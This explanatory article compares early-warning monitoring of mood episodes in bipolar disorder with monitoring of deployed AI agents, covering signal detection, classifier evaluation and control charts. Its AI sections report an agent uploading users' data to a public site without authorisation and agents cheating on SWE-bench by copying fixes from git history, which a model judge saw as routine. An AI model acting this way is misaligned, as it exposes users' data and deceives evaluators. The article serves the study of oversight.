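# Early-warning monitoring from behavioural traces in bipolar disorder and in deployed AI systems

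## What are these monitoring systems trying to detect?

Early-warning monitoring means recording behaviour continuously to notice trouble soon enough to act on it. Psychiatric researchers have tried it with people who have bipolar disorder, using the records of sleep, movement and communication that phones and wearables produce. AI developers now watch the outputs and actions of their deployed systems for abnormal behaviour, often with the same statistical tools. Although an illness with diagnostic criteria is very different from a software failure, both groups have to infer a rare condition from recorded behaviour and decide how much suspicion justifies an alarm.

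### Bipolar disorder and its episodes

Bipolar disorder is a mental health condition in which a person has periods of abnormally high and abnormally low mood. The World Health Organization estimates in *Bipolar disorder* (2025) that 37 million people, or 0.5% of the world's population, had it in 2021. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, puts the figure above 1%.

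During a manic episode, a person has an extremely high or irritable mood and a lot of energy, needs less sleep, talks quickly, and may overspend, take sexual risks or form grandiose beliefs. Hypomania is a milder form that usually disrupts daily life less. In a depressive episode, sadness, emptiness or loss of interest lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. People with bipolar I disorder have had at least one manic episode, while people with bipolar II disorder have had hypomania and depression but never mania. All of these episodes are called mood episodes, and the stable mood between them is called euthymia. But manic and depressive features can mix, and some symptoms persist below the diagnostic threshold, as Langner, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating behavioral inertia in passively sensed smartphone parameters*.

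Bipolar episodes generally develop over several days to weeks, according to *Aims and structure of the German Research Consortium BipoLife* (2016). Psychiatrists usually see patients only once every few weeks or months, especially when the patients are well, as Mühlbauer, Bauer and colleagues (2018) note in the protocol for a trial of smartphone alarms, *Effectiveness of smartphone-based ambulatory assessment (SBAA-BD) including a predicting system*. An episode can therefore begin and reach full strength between appointments. The patient has to notice it, typically by keeping a mood chart, a daily self-rating of mood, sleep and medication. Many patients tire of charting during long periods of stable mood (euthymia). The ratings also become less reliable just when they are needed, because an emerging episode affects the patient's judgement.

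Self-report is least reliable in mania, because someone who feels unusually happy and energetic has little reason to report a symptom. Psychiatrists call this lack of awareness poor insight. Chang and Huang (2025), in *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, assessed 52 inpatients with mania and found a correlation of 0.81 between symptom severity and poor insight. This figure is somewhat inflated because the severity scale itself includes an item on insight. The patients had also been in hospital for three weeks on average, so the study is weak evidence about the first days of an episode. Chang and Huang also cite earlier comparisons that found poorer insight in mania than in depression or remission.

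Passive sensing, the collection of data from a phone or wearable without asking the person to do anything, could avoid both the boredom and the bias. Researchers call the next step, inferring a person's state from those data, digital phenotyping. In *Passive sensing at scale to advance the understanding of mental health*, Doherty, Bucci and colleagues (2025) judged the evidence too immature to guide care reliably. One difficulty is that episodes are rare. Langner and colleagues analysed a year of phone data from 29 patients, whom a psychologist interviewed every two weeks. The 10,587 patient-days contained 50 episodes, about one per 210 patient-days.

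### AI agents and the traces they leave

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or command line. The model is usually a large language model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model proposes an action, a surrounding program executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as systems that can act in the world "with limited human oversight".

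*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary run in which an agent had to find the invented references in a bibliography. The agent read the file, noticed that three entries had odd-looking article identifiers, and looked up their titles in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. It then tried two web search engines without success, and a Google Scholar script that failed because a software component was missing. Finally, it wrote the three titles into an answer file. The agent passed all nine tests.

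The answer file is the run's output, and the commands and queries are its tool calls. The chain of thought is the line or two of reasoning the model wrote before each action, such as a remark that the three titles looked suspicious. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including its messages, tool calls and any recorded reasoning. Another trace is the probability the model assigned to each token as it wrote. Token probabilities can serve as a measure of confidence, but Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, warns that a response may look confident and still be poorly calibrated for factual correctness.

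A trajectory doesn't record everything an agent does. If an agent runs a helper script that reads a user's private keys and uploads them, the trajectory contains only the command that ran the script, not the keys or their destination. Some providers also encrypt the reasoning. Bühler and colleagues therefore record the agent from outside, by logging network traffic and the requests that the agent and its scripts make to the operating system. They distrust the trajectory because it comes partly from the agent being monitored, much as a psychiatrist distrusts a mood chart that a patient fills in during mania.

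For an AI agent, harm means damage that its actions cause to people or to their data, property or computer systems. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has disclosed several cases since September 2026. In one that Bühler and colleagues describe, an agent already had the correct data but uploaded it to a public website without authorisation, solely to get a link that its browser tool could cite. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online* that more than 50 images from ChatGPT users appeared online. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that two incidents the company rated "critical" came to light only months later.

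Much of what monitors look for is not harm in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a hazard, which has the potential to cause harm, from a malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as intended, and from misalignment, a propensity to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. An agent that cheats on a test is misbehaving even if nobody is immediately worse off. Psychiatry has a standard interview for deciding whether an episode took place, but there is no equally established procedure for agents, and people still decide case by case what counts as misbehaviour.

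### Recognising, predicting and preventing

"Detection" can mean three separate tasks. Recognition means working out from current data that a person is in an episode now. Prediction means raising the alarm some time before an episode begins. Prevention means that somebody acts on the alarm and the episode fails to develop, or does less damage. Success at one task is poor evidence of success at the next. Of the 57 studies that Kutcher and colleagues reviewed, 49 measured changes in mood state and only 9 measured shifts before an episode. Ebner-Priemer, Deserno and Reichert (2026), in *Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life*, report that observational studies reach over 95% accuracy in predicting new episodes, but every randomised trial so far of using digital phenotyping to predict and prevent them has failed.

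Preventing an episode requires more than a correct alarm. In the trial that Mühlbauer and colleagues designed, an alarm goes by email to a study centre, a psychiatrist contacts the patient and judges whether an episode is developing, and the two then discuss treatment. Prevention fails if the psychiatrist reaches the patient too late or the treatment does not work. The control group uses the same monitoring app, but nobody forwards its alarms, so the comparison isolates the effect of acting on them.

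Whether an alarm on an AI agent detects or predicts depends on which event is the target. A rule that fires when an agent reads a private key detects the reading, but if the feared event is the upload of that key, the same alarm is a prediction. Similarly, catching a hypomanic episode on its third day is late for the hypomania but early for a hospital admission that might follow. Xie lists possible responses to an alarm, including human review, a fallback system and the suspension of a feature. A mood episode takes days to build, but an agent can publish a file with one command, which leaves little time to respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that autonomy makes it harder for humans to intervene before a failure causes harm.

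### Unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour

Many monitors measure distance from a baseline, the period or data that the designers take as normal, rather than illness or harm itself. A patient on holiday may travel further, walk more and make fewer calls, all of which Mühlbauer and colleagues track. Their protocol lets patients pause monitoring during holidays or physical illness. It counts an alarm as false only if no episode is present and the patient's circumstances do not explain the signal. If a patient forgot to pause monitoring and the holiday set off an alarm, that alarm would not count as false, even though no episode was present.

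An ordinary bad day can look much like the beginning of an illness. *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* (Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans, 2026) cites studies in which an unpleasant event raises a person's negative mood by half to one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). In the paper's simulations, oncoming depression produces shifts of 0.25 to 1.5 standard deviations.

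A new kind of task can change an agent's behaviour much as the holiday changes a person's. Suppose an agent has spent months editing code on one machine and then receives the bibliography task. Its queries to Crossref and the search engines would be unlike anything in its baseline, even though they would be what the user wanted. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends automatic alerts on unusual sequences of tool calls, and these queries could well trigger one.

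Harmful behaviour can also look routine. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) discusses agents that cheated on SWE-bench, a test in which an agent must repair known software faults. The agents ran `git log`, a command that lists a project's past changes, and copied the official repair from the history. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge such an action, it described the command as "a routine investigation step", which is usually true when programmers run it. The model recognised the cheating only after the researchers supplied a report of the exploit. The researchers therefore compare groups of runs, highlight the actions that one group performs more than the others, and leave the verdict to a human reviewer. Xie proposes "Has the system's behavior changed?" as the central question for deployed models. Data can answer that question, but a yes does not show whether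 the change is for the worse.

### Signal detection theory

A monitor usually reduces each case, such as a patient-week or an agent run, to a score, with higher scores indicating more suspicion. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for problems such as reading a radar screen, models these scores as two overlapping distributions, one for normal cases and a higher one for true events. The designer picks a threshold, and every score above it sets off an alarm. Each case is then a true alarm, a false alarm, a missed event, or a normal case that the monitor correctly leaves alone.

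Suppose a monitor's scores for normal cases and for events form two bell curves of equal width, with the event average 1.5 standard deviations higher. A threshold one standard deviation above the normal average catches 69% of events and flags 16% of normal cases. Raising it to two standard deviations cuts false alarms to 2% of normal cases, but the monitor then catches only 31% of events. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Reducing both requires better data or a better way of turning the data into a score.

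The table applies the lower threshold to 1,000 invented patient-weeks, 100 of which fall within a mood episode.

| | Episode | No episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 69 | 143 | 212 |
| No alarm | 31 | 757 | 788 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how often the event occurs among everything monitored, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of events that the monitor flags: 69 of 100, or 69%. Specificity is the share of normal cases that it leaves unflagged: 757 of 900, or 84%. The false-alarm rate is one minus specificity, or 16%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true: 69 of 212, or 33%. People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value because both have the same numerator, 69, but sensitivity is a share of events and positive predictive value is a share of alarms. Positive predictive value is the figure that matters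 to a psychiatrist who has received an alarm.

The monitor's accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, is 83% in this table, lower than the 90% it would score if it never raised an alarm.

Small samples add further uncertainty. The security rules of Bühler and colleagues raised no false alarms in 50 runs, an observed specificity of 100%, but a system with a true false-alarm rate of 6% would also raise none in 50 independent runs about one time in twenty.

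Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold, so researchers often prefer to report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which does not depend on any single threshold. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it (AUC, or AUROC in many papers) equals the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The two bell curves above have an AUC of about 0.86.

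An AUC of 0.86 sounds good, and as a measure of how well the score ranks cases it is. It cannot say how many alarms will be true, because it compares one event with one normal case and so ignores how many of each there are. Positive predictive value depends heavily on that:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

If only 10 of the 1,000 weeks contain an episode, and the curves and threshold stay the same, the AUC is still 0.86. But the monitor raises about 7 true alarms and 157 false ones, so its positive predictive value falls from 33% to 4%. The AUC also covers every possible threshold, including those that would flag half of all normal weeks, which no clinic would choose.

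A study of 24 patients, included in the review by Kutcher and colleagues, shows the problem in real data. Its model had nearly the same AUC for depressive episodes (0.89) as for manic ones (0.88). But the F1-score, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value that leans towards the lower of the two, was 0.65 for depression and 0.25 for mania. An F1-score of 0.25 means that either the model missed at least three-quarters of the mania or at least three-quarters of its alarms for mania were false. A lower base rate of mania is a likely reason for the gap in F1-scores, though a badly placed threshold could also produce it.

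## Which everyday behaviours change during a mood episode?

A wristband measures acceleration and pulse, while a phone logs its position, its calls and every screen unlock. These readings don't show behaviour in a form that a psychiatrist would recognise. Researchers condense them into features, which are numbers that each summarise one aspect of behaviour over a set period, such as average daily steps over two weeks. The monitor calculates its score from these features.

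### From sensor readings to features

Estimating bedtime from phone use requires several decisions. Lopaczynski, Merranko and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement between smartphone-based mobile sensing and actigraphy sleep metrics*, estimated sleep from the phones of 23 people aged 14 to 25 with bipolar disorder. They split the hours from 9 p.m. to 11 a.m. into one-hour blocks and counted blocks without phone use as sleep. Someone who put the phone down at 10:30 p.m. would have a first empty block at 11:00, so the researchers moved every bedtime half an hour earlier and every waking time half an hour later. The phone estimates typically differed from those of a research-grade motion-sensing watch by under 21 minutes for bedtime, waking time and total sleep. The typical difference for time awake during the night was 49 minutes, probably because people who lie awake don't always pick up their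 phones. The fixed window can also cause errors, since a depressed patient who sleeps until 1 p.m. would seem to wake at about 11 a.m. Only four participants had any hypomanic symptoms during the comparison, so the method's accuracy in mania is largely unknown.

One measurement can yield several features. The average gives its usual level, and the standard deviation shows how irregular it is. A z-score shows how far one day departs from the patient's own average:

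z = (today's value − patient's average) ÷ patient's standard deviation

If a patient usually falls asleep at 1 a.m., with a standard deviation of one hour, a night when she falls asleep at 10 p.m. has a z-score of −3. The same bedtime would be ordinary for somebody else. Researchers also measure inertia, or how closely today's value resembles yesterday's. Langner and colleagues found only low correlations between inertia and average level in their phone data, which suggests the two features carry different information.

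*Accurately predicting mood episodes in mood disorder patients* (Lim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) used sleep records to estimate each patient's circadian phase, the timing of the body's 24-hour clock, which a wristband cannot measure. The researchers fed the times of sleep and waking into a mathematical model of the clock, treating waking hours as light and sleeping hours as dark. The model simulates the daily rise and fall of core body temperature. The hormone melatonin is estimated to begin rising seven hours before the temperature's lowest point, and the time of this rise is the standard marker of circadian phase. The researchers combined circadian phase with the strength of the rhythm and ten measures of sleep, then took the average, standard deviation and z-score of each of these 12 quantities to produce 36 features. All 36 are calculated from the times at which a person slept and woke,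 so the "circadian" features summarise sleep and add no independent measurement of the clock.

*Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* (Halabi, Alda and colleagues, 2026) computed 12 features for each of 21 measurements, 252 in all. Several of these use a Fourier transform, which breaks a fluctuating record into regular waves of different speeds. One is spectral entropy, which is low when a few waves account for most of the fluctuation and high when many contribute about equally. A patient whose activity follows the same pattern day after day has low spectral entropy, whether she is very active or hardly moves.

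### Sleep, activity and light

Kutcher and colleagues sort the traces in the 57 studies they reviewed into eight groups. Sleep, physical activity, location, speech and social contact by phone all correspond to diagnostic criteria for mood episodes, so they change partly by definition. It remains unclear how reliably sensors detect these changes and whether the changes look the same in different patients. Most of the studies are too small to answer either question. Of the 57, 34 (60%) had 50 participants or fewer, and 24 monitored people for 100 days or less. Few examined the period before an episode, so most of the findings describe people who are already ill.

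Sleep shows one of the clearer patterns. In mania people sleep less and their daily rhythm moves earlier, while in depression sleep becomes longer or more variable and the rhythm moves later. In the models that Lim and colleagues built, the z-score of circadian phase influenced the output more than any other feature. A later phase than usual was associated with depression and an earlier one with mania. The depressive pattern was clear in patients with bipolar I disorder or major depression (depression without mania or hypomania) but less so in bipolar II. They found no distinct pattern for hypomania, which limits early warning because psychiatrists hope to catch an episode while it is still mild. These associations also do not show that a disturbed body clock causes episodes. *Interoceptive-autonomic pathways in mood state transitions in bipolar disorder* (2026), a brief review, says the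 relationship between circadian disturbance and changes of mood state is still unclear.

Researchers have studied physical activity more than any other trace, in 21 of the 57 studies. It rises in mania and falls in depression, as the diagnostic criteria would suggest. Its timing also changes. Gershon and colleagues, whose work Kutcher and colleagues review, found that depressed patients became active later in the day, were most active around midday and did little in the evening.

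Findings on variability are less consistent. In a small inpatient study by Jakobsen and colleagues, patients moved more irregularly during mania than when they were well. Halabi and colleagues found that activity became more regular from day to day during hypomanic symptoms, with spectral entropy falling by 1.92 standard deviations. The results may be compatible, because the first study followed inpatients with full mania and the second followed outpatients who rated their own symptoms. But spectral entropy also tends to be lower in shorter records, so it should be compared only between records of equal length. Halabi and colleagues describe a seven-day window in one part of their methods and unbroken segments of more than seven days in another.

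*A systematic exploration of digital biomarkers for the detection of depressive episodes* (2026), an earlier study by the same research group, followed 133 patients for a median of 251 days. During depressive episodes, activity and mood also varied less from day to day, while the time taken to fall asleep varied more. If activity becomes more regular in both kinds of episode, that regularity alone cannot show which kind has begun.

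Seven studies measured light. Esaki and colleagues put light sensors in the bedrooms of more than 100 Japanese patients for a week and then followed them for up to two years. Patients whose bedrooms averaged 3 lux or more at night, which is still dim, had higher rates of hypomania at the time and of manic or hypomanic relapse later. Brighter light during the day was associated with milder depression and fewer depressive relapses. These findings agree, but four of the seven studies come from this one group of patients and the other three from a single Korean consortium. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a person who barely sleeps may leave the lamp on and a depressed person may stay indoors.

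### Location, phone use and typing

Thirteen studies tracked patients' location using GPS, Wi-Fi or mobile-phone masts. They generally found that patients with depression travel less, spend longer at each stop and divide their time among fewer places. The results for mania conflict. Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues found that phones switched masts more often as manic symptoms increased, but Beiwinkel and colleagues, who studied 13 outpatients, found less movement with manic symptoms as well as depressive ones. Ludwig and colleagues could distinguish hypomania from euthymia by the distance patients travelled at over 20 kilometres an hour, but their other location measures gave inconsistent results.

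Depressed patients tend to make fewer calls and leave more of them unanswered, while manic patients tend to call and text more. But in one study that Kutcher and colleagues describe, longer calls were associated with depressive symptoms, and in Ludwig's year-long data no measure of social contact distinguished manic episodes from euthymia. In another of Faurholt-Jepsen's studies, depressed patients made fewer calls but kept the screen on for longer, so a measure that combined all phone activity might show no change.

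Findings on typing are even less consistent. The BiAffect app records how people type without storing a diary of their mood, and two groups used it to study the backspace key. Liu and colleagues found higher mania ratings in people who used the key often than in those who used it rarely. Zulueta and colleagues instead found less backspacing as manic symptoms rose. Anyone building a monitor needs to know which pattern to expect, and both are plausible because a person typing in a rush makes more mistakes but may not stop to correct them.

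### Speech and heart rate

Speech seems to distinguish mania better than depression. Kutcher and colleagues report three studies that tested both. The AUC was 0.89 for mania and 0.78 for depression in 28 outpatients, 0.90 and 0.86 in 93 inpatients, and 0.81 and 0.67 in a study of only 6 people. Researchers agree less on which voice qualities matter. Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues recorded phone calls for an average of 208 days and found different markers in men and women. Volume and clarity tracked depression in men, but no marker tracked it significantly in women.

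Researchers often measure heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats. In a three-day outpatient study, it was higher in mania than in depression or euthymia, but in a study of inpatients it rose as patients recovered from either mania or depression, which implies that mania lowers it. Average heart rate may be more useful. It was the strongest predictor of hypomania in *Digital phenotyping in bipolar disorder* (Lipschitz, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The skin's electrical conductance, which changes with sweat, is the least studied trace, with three studies. It was lower in depression, but all the participants were inpatients, and a hospital ward removes much of the exercise, heat and stress that would affect the reading in ordinary life.

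### Three classifiers

Any single trace overlaps heavily between ill and well periods, so researchers combine traces with machine learning. They train a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) on labelled examples, then measure how well it sorts examples that were not used in training. Lim and colleagues, Lipschitz and colleagues and Halabi and colleagues all report high AUCs, but for different tasks.

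| Study | People analysed | Passive data | What counted as ill | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | 168, of whom 111 had bipolar disorder and 57 major depression | 36 sleep and circadian features | A mood episode on the following day | Later days from the same people | Depression 0.80, mania 0.98, hypomania 0.95 |
| Lipschitz and colleagues | 54 with bipolar disorder | 17 Fitbit features, averaged over two weeks | Self-rated symptoms above a cutoff in the same two weeks | Each person's most recent observations | Depression 0.860, mania or hypomania 0.852 |
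| Halabi and colleagues | 43 of the 178 they followed | Activity and sleep from an Oura smart ring | Self-rated manic symptoms above a cutoff in the same period | People absent from the training data | Hypomanic symptoms 0.91 |

Only Lim and colleagues tried to predict anything, and a model could do well at predicting episodes on "the following day" by recognising a current episode and assuming that it would continue. Their data covered 44,787 days, 6,955 of them within a mood episode. The patients had 235 recurrences in total, so at most 235 of those days can have been the first day of an episode. The patient was therefore already ill the day before on at least 96% of the episode days.

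The AUC of 0.98 for mania is also based on only 21 episodes, which made up 0.63% of the days. Nearly all of them coincided with a change of medication, and only one occurred in a patient whose treatment stayed the same. Psychiatric drugs can alter sleep, so the model may be detecting the treatment as well as the illness. Lim and colleagues concluded that medication did not explain their results, but they had enough cases to test this only for depression.

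### The train-test split

A test can overstate a classifier's performance if the test data resemble the training data too closely. Lim and colleagues first trained on a random 80% of their data and tested on the rest, which gave an AUC of 0.925 for depression. With a random split, the training data can include Monday and Wednesday of a depressive episode while the test data include Tuesday. The three days will be very similar, particularly when features such as averages and standard deviations span several days.

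The researchers then trained the model on a 60-day stretch from each patient, half of it within episodes, and tested it on later data. The AUC for depression fell to 0.80, and with 30-day stretches it fell to 0.75. Some of the drop will be due to the smaller training set, but testing on later data is much closer to how a clinic would use the model. The AUC for mania barely changed, but there were so few manic episodes that this is only weakly reassuring.

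Splitting the data by time still puts the same people in both the training and test sets. Lipschitz and colleagues trained on the earliest 80% of each person's observations (84% of the total after rounding) and tested on the rest. Their best model combined many decision trees and accounted for the similarity between measurements from the same person. Testing on later data from the same people is reasonable if the clinic already has months of labelled data on every patient, and a personalised monitor might work that way. However, this test provides little evidence of how well the model would work for a patient who enrolled last week.

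If researchers calculate one AUC over everybody's observations, a model can also score well by telling people apart. Suppose one patient has a resting heart rate of 85 and is depressed for most of the year, and another has a resting heart rate of 60 and is rarely depressed. A model that associates 85 with depression will rank most of their later fortnights correctly without detecting a change in either of them. Researchers could check for this by comparing the model with one that uses only how often each person was ill during training.

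Kutcher and colleagues include a speech study of 21 inpatients by Pan and colleagues. The best method in that study reached an AUC of 0.886 within individuals but 0.727 across them.

Halabi and colleagues assigned all of a participant's data to either training or testing, so their AUC of 0.91 applies to people whose data the model was not trained on. But they made the task easier in other ways. The analysis left out the 135 patients who never had a symptomatic interval, and in a clinic those patients could produce a large share of the false alarms. It also left out transitional periods and weeks with depressive symptoms, so the classifier only had to separate clear hypomanic symptoms from clear euthymia. Its sensitivity was 92%, its specificity 88% and its positive predictive value 66%, in a sample where a fifth of the observations were symptomatic. The researchers chose the alarm threshold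 using the test predictions, which makes these three figures somewhat optimistic but does not affect the AUC.

### Infrequent and self-rated labels

A classifier learns from its labels, which are much sparser than the sensor data. A wearable may record movement every minute, while a psychiatrist rates mood once a month or less. In *Ensemble Approach to Combining Episode Prediction Models* (2023), clinicians established the onset of episodes at assessments three months apart. A patient who had a week of hypomania shortly after one appointment would have to remember it and date it correctly at the next. If the date is a week out, the classifier learns from seven wrongly labelled days in the period when behaviour was changing.

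More frequent contact reduces the error. *Behavioral and Self-reported Data Collected From Smartphones* (2022) describes a study in which researchers saw patients at least every three months, phoned them every two weeks, and invited them in for a full assessment if their mood seemed to have changed. The BipoSense studies in Germany, from which Langner and colleagues' data come, held a diagnostic interview every two weeks.

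Self-ratings are easy enough to collect weekly, but they depend on patients recognising their own symptoms. Halabi and colleagues wanted a monitor for patients who under-report hypomania, yet their labels came from the Altman Self-Rating Mania Scale, on which patients score five symptoms from 0 to 4. If a hypomanic patient noticed nothing unusual, the week was labelled euthymic, and a monitor that correctly flagged it would have been scored as wrong. Daily self-ratings of mood, energy and anxiety reached an AUC of 0.93, against 0.91 for the ring, but the same person supplied both the daily ratings and the weekly label. This gave self-report an advantage, which makes the ring's near-equal score more impressive.

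The sleep model's predictions depended heavily on the cutoff used to define a symptomatic period. Halabi and colleagues counted a score of 10 or more as symptomatic, whereas the usual screening cutoff is 6. When they retrained the model with the lower cutoff, the AUC hardly changed (0.89 instead of 0.91), but the two models' predictions were almost uncorrelated (0.016) across the 211 observations that both had scored. They interpret this as evidence that the two cutoffs capture different sets of symptomatic periods. But every period that meets the higher cutoff also meets the lower one, so the two models ought to agree at least about the severe cases. It is therefore doubtful that either has found a stable signature of hypomania.

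### Missing data

People take devices off, forget to charge them or stop answering questions, and researchers often drop the incomplete records. Lim and colleagues excluded 256 of the 425 patients (60%) in their wearable study for having fewer than 30 days of complete sleep data. Halabi and colleagues identified 4,774 euthymic segments but kept only the 1,216 that were long and complete enough. Lipschitz and colleagues tried to keep more people, excluding 11 of 65 and filling gaps on 4.3% of days with estimates from the remaining data. A model that works only for patients with excellent records has limited use in a clinic, and those patients may differ from the rest in how ill they are.

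Gaps in the data may be a sign of illness. Kutcher and colleagues suggest that a depressed patient may stop wearing a device out of fatigue or withdrawal, and that erratic use could indicate mania. In their work on obsessive-compulsive disorder, patients were more likely to recharge their devices and answer questions when symptoms were mild. Halabi and colleagues found the reverse in hypomania. Patients missed 7.8% of daily self-ratings during symptomatic intervals and 24.2% when euthymic, and their activity data were also more complete during symptomatic intervals. This may partly reflect the design, since a week without an Altman score received no label and was left out of the comparison.

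In a third study, *Demographic and Clinical Characteristics Influencing Ecological Momentary Assessment Compliance* (2026), 100 patients answered questions on their phones for two weeks. Median response rates were lower in mania or hypomania (69%) and depression (67%) than in euthymia (79%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Missed responses might therefore be a warning sign in one group of patients and a sign of health in another, and a monitor would have to learn which applies to the group it is monitoring.

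Some gaps in the data come from how the device takes measurements. *Integrating active and passive digital phenotyping* (Stromberg, Bohnert and colleagues, 2025) used Fitbit data from 252 adults with bipolar disorder. The data included a resting heart rate only for days with at least 30 minutes of stillness, so a very restless patient could lose that measurement on the days when it would be most informative. Filling the gap with an estimate based on calmer days would make the patient look well.

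### External validation

The usual remedy for an over-optimistic test is external validation, which means trying a finished model on data from another group of patients, preferably at another hospital. Kutcher and colleagues found that nobody had done this for any of the predictive models they reviewed. They judged that every model's analysis had some risk of bias, mainly because complex models were trained on few people and few episodes.

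Accuracy is likely to fall with other patients and devices. Lim and colleagues studied only Korean patients aged 18 to 35, whose sleep may differ from that of older patients. Manufacturers also use their own undisclosed methods to convert movement and pulse into sleep stages, so a Fitbit and an Oura ring may measure "deep sleep" differently. Halabi and colleagues note that Oura developed its method mainly on people without psychiatric illness, and that it may be less accurate during mood episodes, when sleep is disturbed. They describe their own test as internal validation because the people held back for testing came from the same two Canadian hospitals as the people used for training and wore the same model of ring.

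## How does a stream of measurements become an alarm?

A control chart is a running plot of a measurement with limits that trigger an alarm when crossed. The engineer Walter Shewhart devised it in the 1920s to monitor factory production. It needs only a record of normal behaviour, whereas a classifier has to learn from labelled episodes, which are scarce. In *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes*, Smit, Schat and Ceulemans (2022) explain the idea with a machine that fills water bottles. The volume varies slightly from bottle to bottle even when the machine works well, so a mechanic has to know how much variation is normal before deciding that something has broken. The same calculation works for hours of sleep, or for how often users correct a language model, which is one of the scores Xie suggests monitoring.

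### The baseline and Shewhart's rule

Monitoring starts with a baseline period, which gives the measurement's normal mean and standard deviation. Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, used 28 days of phone location data from each patient for the baseline. They accepted only days when a clinician's fortnightly ratings showed no mood episode, and postponed the baseline for patients who joined the study while ill.

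An invented patient sleeps an average of 7.5 hours a night during her baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.8 hours. Shewhart's original rule raises an alarm when a single value lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, which for her is less than 5.1 hours or more than 9.9. If her nights follow a bell curve, about one normal night in 370 will fall outside those limits. The rule works well for a large, sudden change, such as a night of three hours' sleep. But it treats every night separately, so if she starts sleeping exactly 6.3 hours every night, 1.5 standard deviations below her mean, it will never raise an alarm.

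Engineers later added rules for suspicious runs of values. *Control charts for monitoring mood stability as a predictor of severe episodes* (Vazquez-Montes, Stevens and colleagues, 2018) applied five rules to patients' weekly questionnaires on mania and depression. One rule was met when six smoothed scores in a row were above the mean and rising. Extra rules catch smaller changes but also shorten the time to a false alarm (textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*). A rule that responds to eight nights in a row on the same side of the mean would by itself give a false alarm after 255 nights on average.

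### The exponentially weighted moving average

Another way to use earlier nights is to plot a running average instead of the raw values. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives the most weight to the latest value and steadily less to older ones:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1)

Here x_t is today's measurement, z_t is today's running average (not a z-score) and z_(t−1) is yesterday's. The average starts at the baseline mean. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on today's measurement. Guth and colleagues set it to 0.15, so today's measurement makes up 15% of the average, yesterday's about 13% and the one from a week ago about 5%.

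A running average fluctuates less than single nights do, because long and short nights partly cancel out. Its limits can therefore be much closer to the mean. Once monitoring has run for a few weeks they settle at:

mean ± Lσ√(λ ÷ (2 − λ))

where σ is the baseline standard deviation and L sets how wide the limits are. The square root comes from adding up the squares of all the weights. With λ at 0.15 it equals 0.285, so the running average has only 28.5% of the spread of single nights. Guth and colleagues used an L of 2.536. For the invented patient, this gives limits of 7.5 ± 0.58, or about 6.92 and 8.08 hours.

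Now suppose she has been monitored for months and her running average is exactly 7.5 hours of sleep. The next night her sleep drops to 6.3 hours, and it stays there.

| Day | Hours slept | EWMA | Alarm (below 6.92)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 7.32 | No |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7.17 | No |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.04 | No |
| 4 | 6.3 | 6.93 | No |
| 5 | 6.3 | 6.83 | Yes |

The chart raises an alarm on day 5, although no single night was unusual enough to trigger Shewhart's rule. If the drop had begun on the first day of monitoring, the alarm would have come on day 3. The full formula multiplies the width of the limits by √(1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)), which narrows them at the start, when the running average has had little time to move from its starting value.

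Mood episodes usually build over days or weeks, so a sudden drop is easier to detect than a typical episode. If the patient's sleep shortened by six minutes each night, the alarm would come on day 11, when she would be sleeping 6.4 hours. Smit and colleagues note that a chart usually can't detect the beginning of a gradual change, because behaviour is still close to normal.

The best λ depends on the size of the change. A small λ averages over many days, which helps detect slight changes but delays the alarm for large ones. *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (2021) compared three EWMA settings and found that a λ of 0.152 worked best for a shift of half a standard deviation, while 0.25 was fastest for a shift of two standard deviations. Guth and colleagues' choice of 0.15 therefore suits fairly small shifts.

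### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up deviations from the baseline instead of averaging them. To detect a fall in sleep, the calculation is:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (μ − x_t)/σ − k)

The sum starts at zero, μ is the baseline mean, and the chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. The constant k allows for ordinary variation, so a night adds to the sum only if it is more than k standard deviations shorter than usual. Any other night reduces the sum, though never below zero. A second sum, with the sign of the deviation reversed, detects increases.

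With k at 0.5 and h at 4, each night of 6.3 hours adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 to the invented patient's sum. The sum reaches the threshold of 4 on day 4 and passes it on day 5, the same day as the EWMA. A single bad night of 5.5 hours would add 2, and four average nights would then bring the sum back to zero.

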